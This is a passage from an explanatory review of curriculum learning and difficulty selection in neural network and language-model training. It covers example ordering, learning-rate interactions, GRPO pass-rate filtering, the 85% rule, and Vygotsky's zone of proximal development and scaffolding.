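The other exception was mislabelled data. Wu and colleagues shuffled the labels of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the images, and easy-first training performed best by a wide margin each time. An image with the wrong label looks "hard", so the curriculum postpones it. At 20% and 60%, the best pacing functions left out the mislabelled images for the entire run. This is a useful way to clean data, but it has little to do with preparing a learner for harder material.

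The same pattern appeared with larger photographs of food. Wu and colleagues noted that they had tested many curricula on few kinds of task, and that they had fixed all their difficulty scores before training. Their results therefore don't rule out a curriculum that adapts to the network, or one for a very different task.

### A hidden change of learning rate

An improvement can also come from the optimizer. Weber, Jumelet and colleagues (2023), in *Curriculum Learning with Adam*, found this while trying to reproduce a method called commentaries, in which a "teacher" network gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 that multiplies its loss. The teacher had learned what looked like a sensible curriculum, giving more weight to low-loss examples at first and adding the rest later.

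Weber and colleagues then replaced the individual weights in each batch with their average, so the teacher could no longer give one example more weight than another. The student network still learned just as fast. Its advantage must therefore have come from the gradual rise of the average weight rather than from the choice of examples.

Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, explains why this matters. It changes each weight of the network by

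$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\hat m$ is a running average of the gradient, $\hat v$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Doubling every gradient doubles both $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$, so the step stays the same. But the two averages have different memories. With the usual settings, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the first covers roughly the last 10 steps and the second roughly the last 1,000. If the gradients grow during training, $\hat m$ keeps up while $\hat v$ lags behind, and the steps become larger. For a gradient that rises steadily from zero, the update at step 1,000 is about 1.5 times what it would be for a constant gradient. The curriculum has in effect raised the learning rate.

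Weber and colleagues tested this explanation by setting both memories to the same length ($\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 0.99$). This removed both the extra step size and the faster learning. Raising the learning rate directly gave the same benefit as the teacher.

Simpler curricula can have this effect too, because sentence length and loss are both related to the size of the gradient. Weber and colleagues fine-tuned a language model called RoBERTa to judge whether two sentences mean the same, starting with 30% of the data. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

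| Learning rate | Curriculum | After 750 steps | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | None | 77.8 | 88.2 |
| Too low | By sentence length | 82.8 | 87.8 |
| Too low | By loss | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| Tuned | None | 87.6 | 90.1 |
| Tuned | By sentence length | 83.2 | 89.1 |
| Tuned | By loss | 79.5 | 90.0 |

When the learning rate was too low, the curricula compensated by effectively raising it, and so looked like a clear success. Once the rate was tuned, a further increase didn't help, and holding back most of the data only slowed learning, which curricula are supposed to speed up. The final scores with and without a curriculum were still close.

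These tests covered small image networks and fine-tuning, so they don't prove that every curriculum works this way. But they show that a comparison is worth little unless the researcher has tuned the learning rate for the network trained without a curriculum.

### A case where order provably matters

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, found a problem in which easy examples really do prepare a network for hard ones. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, all either $+1$ or $-1$. The right answer is the parity of $k$ of them, which means their product:

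$$y = \prod_{j \in S} x_j$$

The network has to find which $k$ positions belong to the set $S$. This is hard when $+1$ and $-1$ are equally common. Flipping any one of the relevant numbers flips the answer, but knowing fewer than all $k$ of them is no help in predicting it. The gradient therefore barely distinguishes the relevant positions from the others.

Now suppose that most of the numbers are $+1$, with an average value $\mu$ between 0 and 1. Abbe and colleagues call such examples sparse, because they contain few $-1$s. The covariance between one number and the answer is then

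$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_i, y) = \begin{cases} \mu^{k-1} - \mu^{k+1} & \text{if } i \text{ is in } S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If 10% of the numbers are $-1$, then $\mu = 0.8$. With six relevant positions, the covariance is 0.118 for each of them and zero for the others, so training can now distinguish them. But if only 1% of the examples are sparse and the rest are balanced, shuffling them together shrinks the gap between relevant and irrelevant positions to about 0.0012, which random variation within a batch can easily hide.

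The curriculum trains on the sparse examples first and then on everything. Abbe and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer can then learn the parity in a number of steps roughly proportional to $d$. They also prove that a fully connected network of similar size needs on the order of $d^2$ steps with shuffled data, if the parity involves at least six numbers and fewer than one example in $d^4$ is sparse. With 100 inputs, that is 100 times as many steps, ignoring constants. The engineer can find the sparse examples by counting the $-1$s, without knowing the answer.

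The proof has some artificial features. One example in $100^4$ is one in 100 million, so the dataset would have to be enormous. The bound for shuffled data applies to a version of gradient descent with added noise. Nobody has proved it for the plain version, although Abbe and colleagues expect it to hold there too. In experiments, they found a similar advantage under less restrictive conditions.

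Elman used exclusive-or, which is a parity of two numbers, as an example of a function whose easy cases teach the wrong rule. Abbe and colleagues' proof avoids that problem by training only the first layer on the easy, sparse examples, so that it learns which inputs matter. The second layer, which combines those inputs into an answer, starts learning only when all the examples are available. The sparse examples help because they reveal the relevant inputs, which the hard examples hide. Putting them first matters because they are too rare to have much effect in a shuffled batch.

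### Text that a model sees only once

Pretraining a language model only partly resembles the short training in which Wu and colleagues found a benefit. Their shortest run was as long as one pass through the data, and a large model typically reads most of its text once. But the best pacing functions in those short runs often kept the dataset small for much of the time, so the network saw the easy images repeatedly and saw little of the hard ones. A model that reads a sorted corpus once gets no extra practice on the easy examples.

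The most favourable evidence is from *Beyond Random Sampling*, in which Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 language models using six difficulty scores, including compressibility, variety of vocabulary and a standard readability formula. The main experiments trained models with half a billion weights on 10 billion tokens. With five of the six scores, sorting the text from easy to hard beat shuffling for about the first 4 billion tokens, and then the lead narrowed. Sorting by variety of vocabulary did best, with a peak score 1.8% above the baseline's after 17.9% fewer steps.

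Zhang and colleagues report that curricula reached the baseline's performance in 18% to 45% fewer steps. The 45% figure is for reaching 99.5% of the baseline's best score. Using a curriculum as a warm-up before switching to shuffled data gave improvements of up to 3.5%.

These figures probably overstate the benefit of the curricula. The three main experiments covered 30 combinations of score and schedule, with one model for each, so the best result will look good partly by luck. Some schedules also changed which texts the model read. The "quadratic" one took about a quarter of its text from the hardest tenth of the data and less than 1% from the easiest tenth. If a model trained that way does better, the cause may be the mixture of texts rather than their order, and only a run with the same mixture in shuffled order could separate the two effects.

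Elgaar and Amiri changed only the order of the texts and saw little benefit in their larger models. They also used a statistical model to divide each training run into phases, and found the same sequence of phases whichever way the texts were ordered. Sorting the texts changed how long each phase lasted and which texts the model was trained on during it.

Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed throughout training, whereas engineers normally lower it. This difference matters a great deal for any experiment on the order of examples.

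### Saving the best data for last

Suppose the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero. The last tenth of the data then has this share of the summed learning rate:

$$\frac{\int_{0.9T}^{T} (1 - t/T)\, dt}{\int_{0}^{T} (1 - t/T)\, dt} = \frac{0.005\,T}{0.5\,T} = 1\%$$

If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the first tenth of training gets 19% of the summed rate and the last tenth gets 1%. The popular cosine schedule, which follows half a wave from peak to trough, is even more lopsided if it ends at zero, and leaves about 0.16% for the last tenth. The summed rate isn't an exact measure of influence, because later training can erase what a model learned early on. Still, an engineer who sorts the data also decides, perhaps unintentionally, which examples will move the weights most.

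In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens of web text, sorted from low to high quality. This order gave a much lower loss on held-out text than shuffling did when the learning rate was constant, but the advantage largely disappeared when the learning rate decayed normally. Longer or deeper decays reduced the advantage more.

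A constant rate isn't a solution by itself, because lowering the rate has a purpose. Each batch gives a slightly wrong direction, and small steps at the end let these errors average out. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that, for language models on ordinary data, a straight-line decay to zero works better than the alternatives it tried. Luo and colleagues therefore looked for another way to reduce the noise. They kept the learning rate constant and averaged the weights from the last six saved copies of the model. These are the average scores on eight benchmarks:

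| Learning rate | Shuffled | Best data last |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Constant, then a late decay | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with averaged weights | 49.94 | 50.95 |

The best combination beat the best ordinary method by 0.39 points. Lowering the learning rate to about a third of its peak and averaging the weights brought the improvement over standard practice to 1.64%. The explanation doesn't fit the table perfectly, since sorting also added 0.6 points under cosine decay, where it should have helped least. Differences this small may partly be noise. The loss curves are more regular, but the held-out text was also high quality, which favours a model recently trained on similar text.

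Luo and colleagues call their ordering a curriculum and acknowledge that they have broadened the term. Starting with easy examples is based on the idea that early lessons make later ones possible, whereas putting the best data last is based on the idea that a model forgets, so the most useful material should be the most recent. The two orderings can conflict. The quality score in these experiments was higher for texts that resembled, among other things, popular answers on an internet forum called "Explain Like I'm Five", which may well be easier than the average web page, so best-last training may put easier texts at the end. A success for best-last training is therefore not evidence for the theory behind school curricula.

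Many developers now save their best data for last, finishing pretraining with "mid-training", a stage that uses a smaller, higher-quality mixture, often with extra mathematics and code. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) examines this stage in more than 250 runs. The main series trained a model with 630 million weights on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on another 21 billion tokens, of which a fixed share was mathematics. It compared saving all the mathematics for the end with mixing it in earlier.

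Whether it was better to add the mathematics early or late depended on the learning-rate schedule. Mixing it in earlier gave a lower final loss on mathematics when the rate fell throughout the last 21 billion tokens, but saving it all for the end was better when the rate stayed constant. Keeping the rate high when the mathematics was introduced and lowering it only near the end of training gave the lowest losses. In all 19 series that varied the timing, the best decay took up between 10% and 40% of the period that included mathematics. An experiment with only one learning-rate schedule could therefore have supported either conclusion.

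The smaller *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found much the same in four runs. Adding curated data in the last 10% of training helped when the learning rate had stayed constant until then, and that run scored highest of the four. With a cosine schedule, the same data left the model slightly worse than before.

The very end of training may not be the best place for high-quality data. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) takes a finished model and measures its loss on each batch it trained on, in the original order. The loss is lowest on the batches that the model has retained best. With a learning rate that drops in steps, the lowest loss can come well before the end. When the researchers retrained the model with high-quality data in a different tenth of the run each time, the best place for the data was where this loss had been lowest.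 Data at the very end has too little effect on the weights, while later training overwrites what the model learned from data at the beginning.

### Reasoning problems

Fine-tuning on mathematics suits a curriculum better, because the problems come in recognisable levels and harder ones often use the methods of easier ones. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, fine-tuned three models of 4 to 8 billion weights on the same 20,000 mathematics problems, changing only the order. They used five kinds of difficulty score. One kind measured the problem itself, for example by the number of reasoning steps in its solution. The other four measured the model's behaviour on the problem: how improbable the text was according to the model, the gap in probability between its first and second choices of word, how uncertain its predictions were, and how much its success varied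 between attempts.

No ordering was best for every model and test. When difficulty was measured by the number of reasoning steps, Llama 8B correctly answered 70.9% of a set of grade-school problems after training on the longest solutions first, 62.5% with a random order and 60.4% with the shortest first. Gemma 4B showed the opposite pattern on harder competition problems, scoring 25.8% with the shortest first, 21.7% with a random order and 19.5% with the longest first. One ordering based on Mistral 7B's own success rate lowered that model's score on all five tests.

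Jia and colleagues conclude that the best direction depends on the model, the task and the score. That may be right, but each test had only 512 problems, so the standard error of a difference between two models is about 3 points. Many of the reported gains are no larger. With so many comparisons, some large differences should also appear by chance. The study is good evidence that easy-first training is not always best, but weaker evidence for any particular rule about when to reverse it.

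*Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (Ding and Ye, 2026) offers a reason why the results vary. The study compared a strict easy-to-hard order, a random order, and a "mix" that followed the curriculum but replaced half of the examples in each stage with random ones. The strict order did best on Sudoku (20.5% correct, against 16.4% for random), the mix on artificial mathematics problems (39.0% against 35.3%), and the random order on programming (60.7% against 58.0% for the curriculum).

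Their explanation concerns what happens to easy problems while the model practises hard ones. If $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the gradients for two levels of difficulty, then a small training step on level $j$ reduces the loss on level $i$ by an amount proportional to $g_i \cdot g_j$. Ding and Ye divide this by what a step on level $i$ itself would achieve:

$$\text{Relative transfer} = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{g_i \cdot g_i}$$

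A value of 1 means that training on level $j$ improves performance on level $i$ as much as training on level $i$ itself does, and a negative value means that it makes performance worse. Training on the hardest Sudokus continued to improve performance on easier ones, so the model could safely stop training on those. This transfer was much weaker in mathematics and programming, where a model that moved on to hard problems lost some of its skill at easy ones.

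Many explanations could fit results from only three tasks. But Ding and Ye also used the measure to decide how much earlier material to bring back, and this adaptive schedule beat all three fixed schedules on every task, with 23.1%, 42.8% and 61.9%. In their account, the trouble with a strict curriculum comes at the end, when the easy material is gone, whereas the usual theory is about the benefits of having easy material at the beginning. The later section on mastery covers mixed practice in more detail.

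The best recent result for easy-first ordering comes from a new difficulty score. In *Level Up*, Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues (2026) rank a series of models from weakest to strongest and look for "transitional problems". A problem is transitional at level $k$ if every model below that level fails it and every model at or above it solves it. This excludes problems that a weak model gets right by luck and a stronger one gets wrong. The models can be different sizes, or copies of one model saved at different points in training.

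Inamdar and colleagues trained small language models on grade-school mathematics and a chess model on puzzles in this way. Ascending through the levels worked better than taking the same transitional problems in random order, and descending was in most cases worse than random. Selecting the transitional problems already changes the training data, so only the comparison with random order shows how much the sequence adds. The ascending order also beat curricula based on problem length, the number of solution steps, and the c-score that Wu and colleagues had used.

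The runs had modest training budgets, so the result is compatible with the benefit Wu and colleagues found in short training. Inamdar and colleagues gave every level equal time and never mixed levels, so a different pacing function, or some review of earlier levels, might change the ranking. The method also requires a series of models that have already attempted the problems. To reduce this work, Inamdar and colleagues identified transitional problems in a small dataset and used text similarity to find matching problems in a larger one. Going up through the levels still worked best with the larger dataset.

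In chess, they also tested levels one at a time. The model they used can imitate players of different strengths, so they set it to each strength in turn, trained it on puzzles from a single level, and measured its progress on puzzles one level above its strength. Training on puzzles from that higher level nearly always helped more than training on easier or harder ones.

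## The zone of proximal development: choosing problems of middling difficulty

The chess model described above learned most from puzzles slightly beyond its current strength. Many machine-learning researchers would say these puzzles are in the model's "zone of proximal development", a term they took from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. In work on language models, the term has come to mean problems that a model gets right about half the time. Training on those problems often helps, but for reasons that have little to do with Vygotsky's theory.

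### What Vygotsky meant

The zone of proximal development is the distance between what a child can do alone and what the same child can do with help. Vygotsky gave the example of two children who both perform like eight-year-olds when they work alone. When an examiner helps them with harder problems, perhaps by asking a leading question or showing the first step, one child solves problems meant for 12-year-olds, while the other gets no further than problems meant for nine-year-olds. The zone is four years for the first child and one year for the second.

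Vygotsky took this distance as a sign of mental functions that were still maturing. A child can use a hint only if the abilities it requires have begun to form, so success with help indicates what the child will soon do alone. He concluded that good teaching stays slightly ahead of development and works on the abilities that are still forming.

Seth Chaiklin (2003), in *The Zone of Proximal Development in Vygotsky's Analysis of Learning and Instruction*, objected that many later readers applied the zone to the learning of any skill and treated it as the range in which a pupil learns most easily. Vygotsky was writing about a child's development from one age to the next, and a pupil can learn many particular skills without developing in that sense. Without development or the helper, the idea becomes advice to set work that is neither too easy nor too hard. *ZBR and ZPD* (2017), whose title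 pairs the Russian and English abbreviations for the zone, found little sign that Chaiklin's correction had changed anything.

The advice about difficulty may be sound, but evidence for it doesn't support Vygotsky's claim, which is harder to test. *The ZPD, Second Language Learning, and the Transposition ~ Transformation Dialectic* mentions the criticism that his method is paradoxical because it tries to observe a child's future abilities by teaching the child now. To support the claim, a test would at least have to show that performance with help predicts later progress better than unaided performance does.

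Machine learning researchers mostly borrowed the simplified version. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, cite the zone for the view that people learn most efficiently from tasks that are "neither too easy nor too hard". *UltraLogic* (2026) equates the zone with a match between a task's difficulty and a model's capacity. *ZPD Detector* (2026) selects training examples near a model's current ability and reports that these were more useful than an equal number of easy or hard ones. This comparison is a reasonable test of matched difficulty, but it doesn't involve a helper. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) acknowledges that the zone traditionally involves a more knowledgeable person, but replaces that person with feedback from the model itself.

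A more faithful mapping would require measuring the model's performance on each problem twice, once without help and once with it. Suppose a model fails each of two problems in all 100 attempts. Given the first line of a solution, it solves one of them 60 times in 100 and never solves the other. Vygotsky's method would distinguish the two problems, but the unaided pass rate is zero for both. If a model solves a problem half the time without help, it can already do that problem, though unreliably.

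### Why a group of attempts favours the middle

The preference for middling problems has a simpler source in the way many engineers train reasoning models. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a common method of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It works as follows:

1. The model writes $G$ separate answers to the same problem.
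2. An automatic check gives each answer a reward $r_i$, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software compares each reward with the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

4. It then changes the weights to make answers with a positive $A_i$, called the advantage, more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

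If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (In practice, the software adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) Generating those eight answers uses computing time, but their rewards give no direction for changing the weights.

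How often this happens depends on the pass rate $p$. If the attempts are independent, all $G$ are correct with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

$$P(\text{no signal}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With $G = 8$, the chance of a wasted group is about 1% at a pass rate of 0.5, 27% at 0.85 and 66% at 0.05. An engineer who wants to avoid wasted groups will therefore choose problems of middling difficulty, without needing a theory of child development.

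The formula also shows that the useful range depends on the size of the group. With 16 attempts instead of eight, the chance of no signal at a pass rate of 0.05 falls from 66% to 44%. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, use this relationship to set the limits of their middle range. If an engineer accepts a chance $\tau$ of getting no signal, the hardest acceptable problems have a pass rate of about

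$$p_{\text{hard}} = 1 - \tau^{1/G}$$

For $\tau = 0.5$, that is 8.3% with eight attempts and 4.2% with 16. More computing power thus makes harder problems useful even though the model is no more capable.

Bae and colleagues give a more general argument for choosing problems of middling difficulty. They consider training with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model. They measure how far the best model under that penalty would be from the starting one by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. They state that, for any $\beta$, the divergence is at least $p(1-p)/2\beta^2$, where $p$ is the starting model's success rate on a problem. This lower bound is largest when $p = 0.5$.

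That bound doesn't hold for small values of $\beta$. At $p = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, their exact formula gives a divergence of 4.3, but the bound puts the minimum at 12.5. When $\beta$ is small, the exact divergence is largest at a pass rate close to $\beta$. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.001$, choosing problems by exact divergence would therefore favour those the model almost never solves. Neither the argument from groups that give no signal nor Bae and colleagues' experiments depend on this bound.

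### Why another calculation gives 85%

A different kind of learner leads to a different number. Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, studied learners that sort examples into two classes and improve by gradient descent. The learner's view of each example is noisy. Let $d$ be an example's distance from the boundary between the classes, so that a larger $d$ means an easier example, and let $s$ be the learner's precision. With noise that follows a bell curve, the probability of a correct answer is $\Phi(sd)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. As precision increases, accuracy on that example improves at the rate

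$$\frac{\partial\, \Phi(sd)}{\partial s} = d\,\varphi(sd)$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve itself. An example on the boundary has $d = 0$, so greater precision doesn't help with it. For a very easy example, $\varphi(sd)$ is almost zero because the learner is nearly always right already. The product is largest when $sd = 1$, which corresponds to an accuracy of $\Phi(1)$, or 84%.

Even that figure depends on the type of noise. The same calculation gives 82% for Laplace noise, which has more extreme values than a bell curve, and 75% for Cauchy noise, which has even more. Accuracy also means something different here than in mathematics training, because guessing gets 50% on a two-way choice but usually far less on a mathematics problem.

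A simple model shows how much the learning rule matters. Suppose that a single number $z$ controls the pass rate through the S-shaped curve $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. One can then calculate how strongly each rule pushes $z$ upwards, assuming enough attempts to estimate $p$ well:

| What the rule does | Strength of the push | At $p$ = 0.05 | At $p$ = 0.5 | At $p$ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the average reward | $p(1-p)$ | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
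| Also divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Raises the logarithm of the pass rate | $1-p$ | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The first two rules give the most influence to problems with a 50% success rate, but the third gives the most to the hardest problems. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops MaxRL, a practical method related to the third rule, and compares it with a version of reinforcement learning, labeled "ZPD", that multiplies each problem's influence by $p(1-p)$. MaxRL did better on both mazes and grade-school mathematics. In the mathematics test, the share of problems solved at least once in 2,048 attempts was about 30% higher with MaxRL.

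The weighting in this comparison favors middling problems more strongly than a simple filter would. Under the table's simplifying assumptions, raising the average reward already gives each problem an influence of $p(1-p)$, so the extra factor squares that influence. A problem with a pass rate of 0.05 then has less than 4% of the influence of one at 0.5. A model that starts out failing nearly everything will hardly learn under such a rule, and in the maze experiment the "ZPD" version barely improved on its random starting weights.

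The 85% rule has also been applied to people. *A Functional Contextualist Approach to Mastery Learning in Vocational Education and Training* cites what it describes as a machine-learning analysis for the claim that a failure rate of about 15% is best for progressive learning. *A Precision Computational Framework for sLORETA Neurofeedback in Mild Cognitive Impairment* proposes a "70% rule" for patients whose thinking or memory has declined, obtained by subtracting another 15 points from 85. Nothing in the original derivation justifies that subtraction. A lower success rate also makes practice harder for these patients, even though the proposal is meant to keep them comfortable. Both papers treat a result calculated for one class of learning rules as a fact about learners in general.

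### What the selection experiments found

Bae and colleagues ran the most direct test of training on problems of middling difficulty. They first fine-tuned a model with 3 billion weights on 1,100 worked solutions, then trained it using GRPO, with 16 attempts at each of 16 problems per step. Their filter measured the model's current pass rate on each problem and replaced problems outside a chosen range, so every batch still contained 16.

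Ordinary GRPO averaged 26.3% on five sets of mathematics problems. Removing only the groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed raised the average to 27.3%. It rose further when training kept only groups with pass rates between 0.1 and 0.9 (28.4%), 0.2 and 0.8 (29.8%), or 0.3 and 0.7 (30.1%). The narrowest range, 0.4 to 0.6, scored 29.9% and needed many more attempts to fill each batch. In a model with 7 billion weights, ordinary GRPO scored 39.6%, removing only those uniform groups gave 39.9%, and the 0.3 to 0.7 range gave 41.8%.

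Most of the gain therefore came from concentrating on the middle rather than from removing useless groups. But filters that removed problems at only one end all scored below ordinary GRPO. Removing only the problems the model always failed gave 24.9%, and removing only those it always solved gave 24.2%, yet removing both gave 27.3%. Neither kind gives any signal from correctness, so it is hard to explain why removing either one hurts while removing both helps. Differences of a point or two may be noise, since a single additional correct answer on one of the five tests raised the score on that test by 3.3 percentage points.

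Measuring difficulty during training seemed to matter. Selecting problems in advance by the starting model's pass rates gave 26.3%, the same as no selection, and using a stronger model to judge difficulty in advance gave 28.4%. When Bae and colleagues tested the starting model on the batches the online filter had chosen, it did worse on the later batches than on the earlier ones. The filter's fixed limits had in effect produced a curriculum, because problems left the range as the model learned to solve them.

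The benefit was smaller in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which divided a set of competition problems according to each starting model's results in eight attempts. "Medium" meant one to seven correct answers and "hard" meant none. These are the average scores on five tests, in per cent:

| Model | Before training | All problems | Medium only | Hard only |
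|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion weights | 30.9 | 37.6 | 38.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion weights | 36.1 | 46.7 | 47.6 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math, 7 billion weights | 21.3 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 19.7 |

Training on medium problems beat training on the full set by only 0.5 to 1 point. The medium group's observed pass rates ran from 12.5% to 87.5%, which is too wide a range to show much about whether 50% is the best target. Training only on hard problems had a clearer effect. It was much worse for the two Qwen models, and the larger one ended slightly below its score before training.

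Lack of signal explains part of this, but a rare success can also do harm. GRPO gives a correct answer an advantage of 2.65 when it is the only correct one of eight, compared with 1 when four are correct. If the model reached that lone correct answer by a lucky guess, GRPO strongly reinforces guessing. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on a single geometry problem that it had sometimes answered correctly without writing any reasoning. After 58 steps, the average length of its answers had fallen from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on one set of competition problems from 39.8% to 25.3%.

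Hard problems didn't always have this effect. Training on one raised a model's score on a standard mathematics test from 64.0% to 71.4%, but training on another lowered it to 48.0%. A low pass rate doesn't show whether a problem is a useful challenge or rewards a bad habit.

Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, asked whether the best level of difficulty changes during training. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on grade-school problems, making eight attempts at each. One version stayed with problems whose current pass rate was between 37.5% and 62.5%. A staged version started with pass rates of 62.5% to 87.5% and moved through five overlapping ranges towards harder problems, changing range when its progress levelled off. A further version sorted the problems once, from easy to hard, by the starting model's pass rates. The figures are averages over three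 runs:

| Training method | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 64.44 |
| Fixed medium range | 64.49 |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 65.22 |
| Staged, after the 25–50% range | 65.91 |
| Staged, after a further 100 updates in the 12.5–37.5% range | 64.05 |

The staged method beat the fixed medium range in all three runs, though that is a small sample. If anything, the comparison favored the other methods, because Li and colleagues reported the best test score each of them reached at any point, but used separate problems to decide when to stop the staged version. The fixed medium range did no better than ordinary GRPO, unlike in Bae and colleagues' experiments.

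It is less clear that moderately hard problems were the cause. The staged model had also practised on easier ranges first, and it had fewer problems to train on because Li and colleagues set some aside to monitor its progress, so they describe the results as comparisons of whole procedures. The simple easy-to-hard order came within 0.7 points of the staged method on average, and within 0.23 in one run.

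The drop in the hardest range also has more than one possible explanation. Every problem that passed the filter in that range had one to three correct attempts out of eight, so each group gave a signal. Reinforced guesses may have caused part of the drop. But in two of the three runs, accuracy on the monitoring problems had already fallen sharply when training continued in the 25–50% range. Li and colleagues went back to the best saved copy before moving to harder problems. A fair control would have trained that same copy for another 100 updates at the old difficulty, to separate the effect of harder problems from that of more training.

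Their records of individual problems are still useful. Of 270 problems that began in the medium range, only 56 were there at the end. A problem's difficulty changes as the model changes, so an engineer has to keep measuring it. Eight attempts give only a rough measurement, since a model with a true pass rate of 50% on a problem will give fewer than three or more than five correct answers 29% of the time.

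### A problem that stays at 50%

A broken problem can also have a pass rate of 50%. Suppose the automatic check for a yes-or-no question chooses the "correct" answer by coin toss each time the model responds. The pass rate will be 50% however capable the model becomes. A group of eight attempts will almost always contain both accepted and rejected answers, so GRPO will calculate advantages of the usual size, but they will be unrelated to what the model wrote. These advantages push the weights in random directions, though they cancel out over many groups.

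A filter for medium pass rates will keep selecting this problem. Sound problems leave the medium range as the model masters them, so the share of broken ones grows. Suppose 20 coin-toss problems had been added to the ones Li and colleagues tracked, and all 20 had stayed in the medium range. They would have made up 7% of the problems in that range at the start and 11% at the end, when only 160 sound problems were left in it.

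A mistake in the answer key that stays the same throughout training has a different effect. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes a problem about the total cost of pills over 14 days, where the key gives the cost for one day, $41. The model correctly worked out $574, and the check rejected it. Such a problem usually has a low pass rate, so a filter may remove it. But if the model sometimes answers $41, training can teach it the mistake.

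Researchers who build robots that explore on their own have long faced the problem of unlearnable tasks. A robot that seeks out whatever it predicts worst may spend all its time watching random noise, which it will never predict well. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan proposed rewarding learning progress instead. *Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot* explains that the robot's software calculates progress as the decrease in its prediction error. Noise produces a large error that doesn't decrease, so the robot stops seeking it out. *An intrinsic value system for developing multiple invariant representations* describes a related theory by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which the reward is the expected improvement of the system's predictor.

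For a model that solves problems, one can measure progress as the change in the pass rate between an earlier period and a recent one:

$$\text{LP}(x) = \left| \bar p_{\text{recent}}(x) - \bar p_{\text{earlier}}(x) \right|$$

A problem that has gone from 30% to 50% scores 0.2. The coin-toss problem stays at 50% and scores zero, apart from random variation. A problem that the model always solves also scores zero. Because the score uses the absolute value of the change, a problem the model has begun to forget gains priority again. According to *Self-organization of early vocal development in infants and machines*, systems that follow learning progress explore easy skills first and then increasingly complex ones. This order emerges without anyone ranking the tasks.

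Random variation is a serious practical problem. With eight attempts in each period and a pass rate of 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two periods' pass rates is 0.25, so a problem whose outcome is a coin toss will often seem to show more progress than one the model is really learning. With 128 attempts in each period, the standard error falls to about 0.06, but the extra attempts take computing time, and the earlier ones may no longer reflect what the model can do.

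*Learning-Zone Energy* (2026) combines the two approaches. It scores each problem using the starting difficulty, the uncertainty $p(1-p)$ and the recent change in the pass rate, which it calls momentum. Models trained on the best-scoring 40% of problems at each step did better on nearly all the tests. All the experiments used mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards. A combined score that adds its parts would still give a coin-toss problem points for uncertainty, whereas multiplying by a momentum of zero would remove them.

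Measured learning progress doesn't distinguish problems just out of a model's reach from hopelessly difficult ones. If the model has failed every attempt so far, its measured progress is zero in both cases. An engineer could tell them apart by giving the model some help and seeing whether it then succeeds, much as Vygotsky's examiner did with the two children.

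## Scaffolding: help that is meant to be withdrawn

Educators call help scaffolding when it is meant to teach children something, rather than to reveal what they are about to learn, as the help from Vygotsky's examiner was. The term comes from *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976), which describes a tutor teaching young children to build a wooden pyramid that they could not have built alone. The tutor caught the child's interest, simplified the task, kept the child on course, pointed out what mattered, eased frustration and demonstrated moves. About half of that work concerns motivation, which has no obvious counterpart in training a network.

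Scaffolding is help that a tutor fits to what the learner can currently do and reduces as the learner improves, so that responsibility for the task passes to the learner. Educators call the reduction fading. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, argues that fading was essential to the idea from the start, although the term dates only from 1989. Pea also asks how anyone can know that students have learned a strategy if they have only ever used it inside a tool that forces it on them. Finding out requires testing students after the help is removed, and the same applies to neural networks.

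### Evidence from children and students

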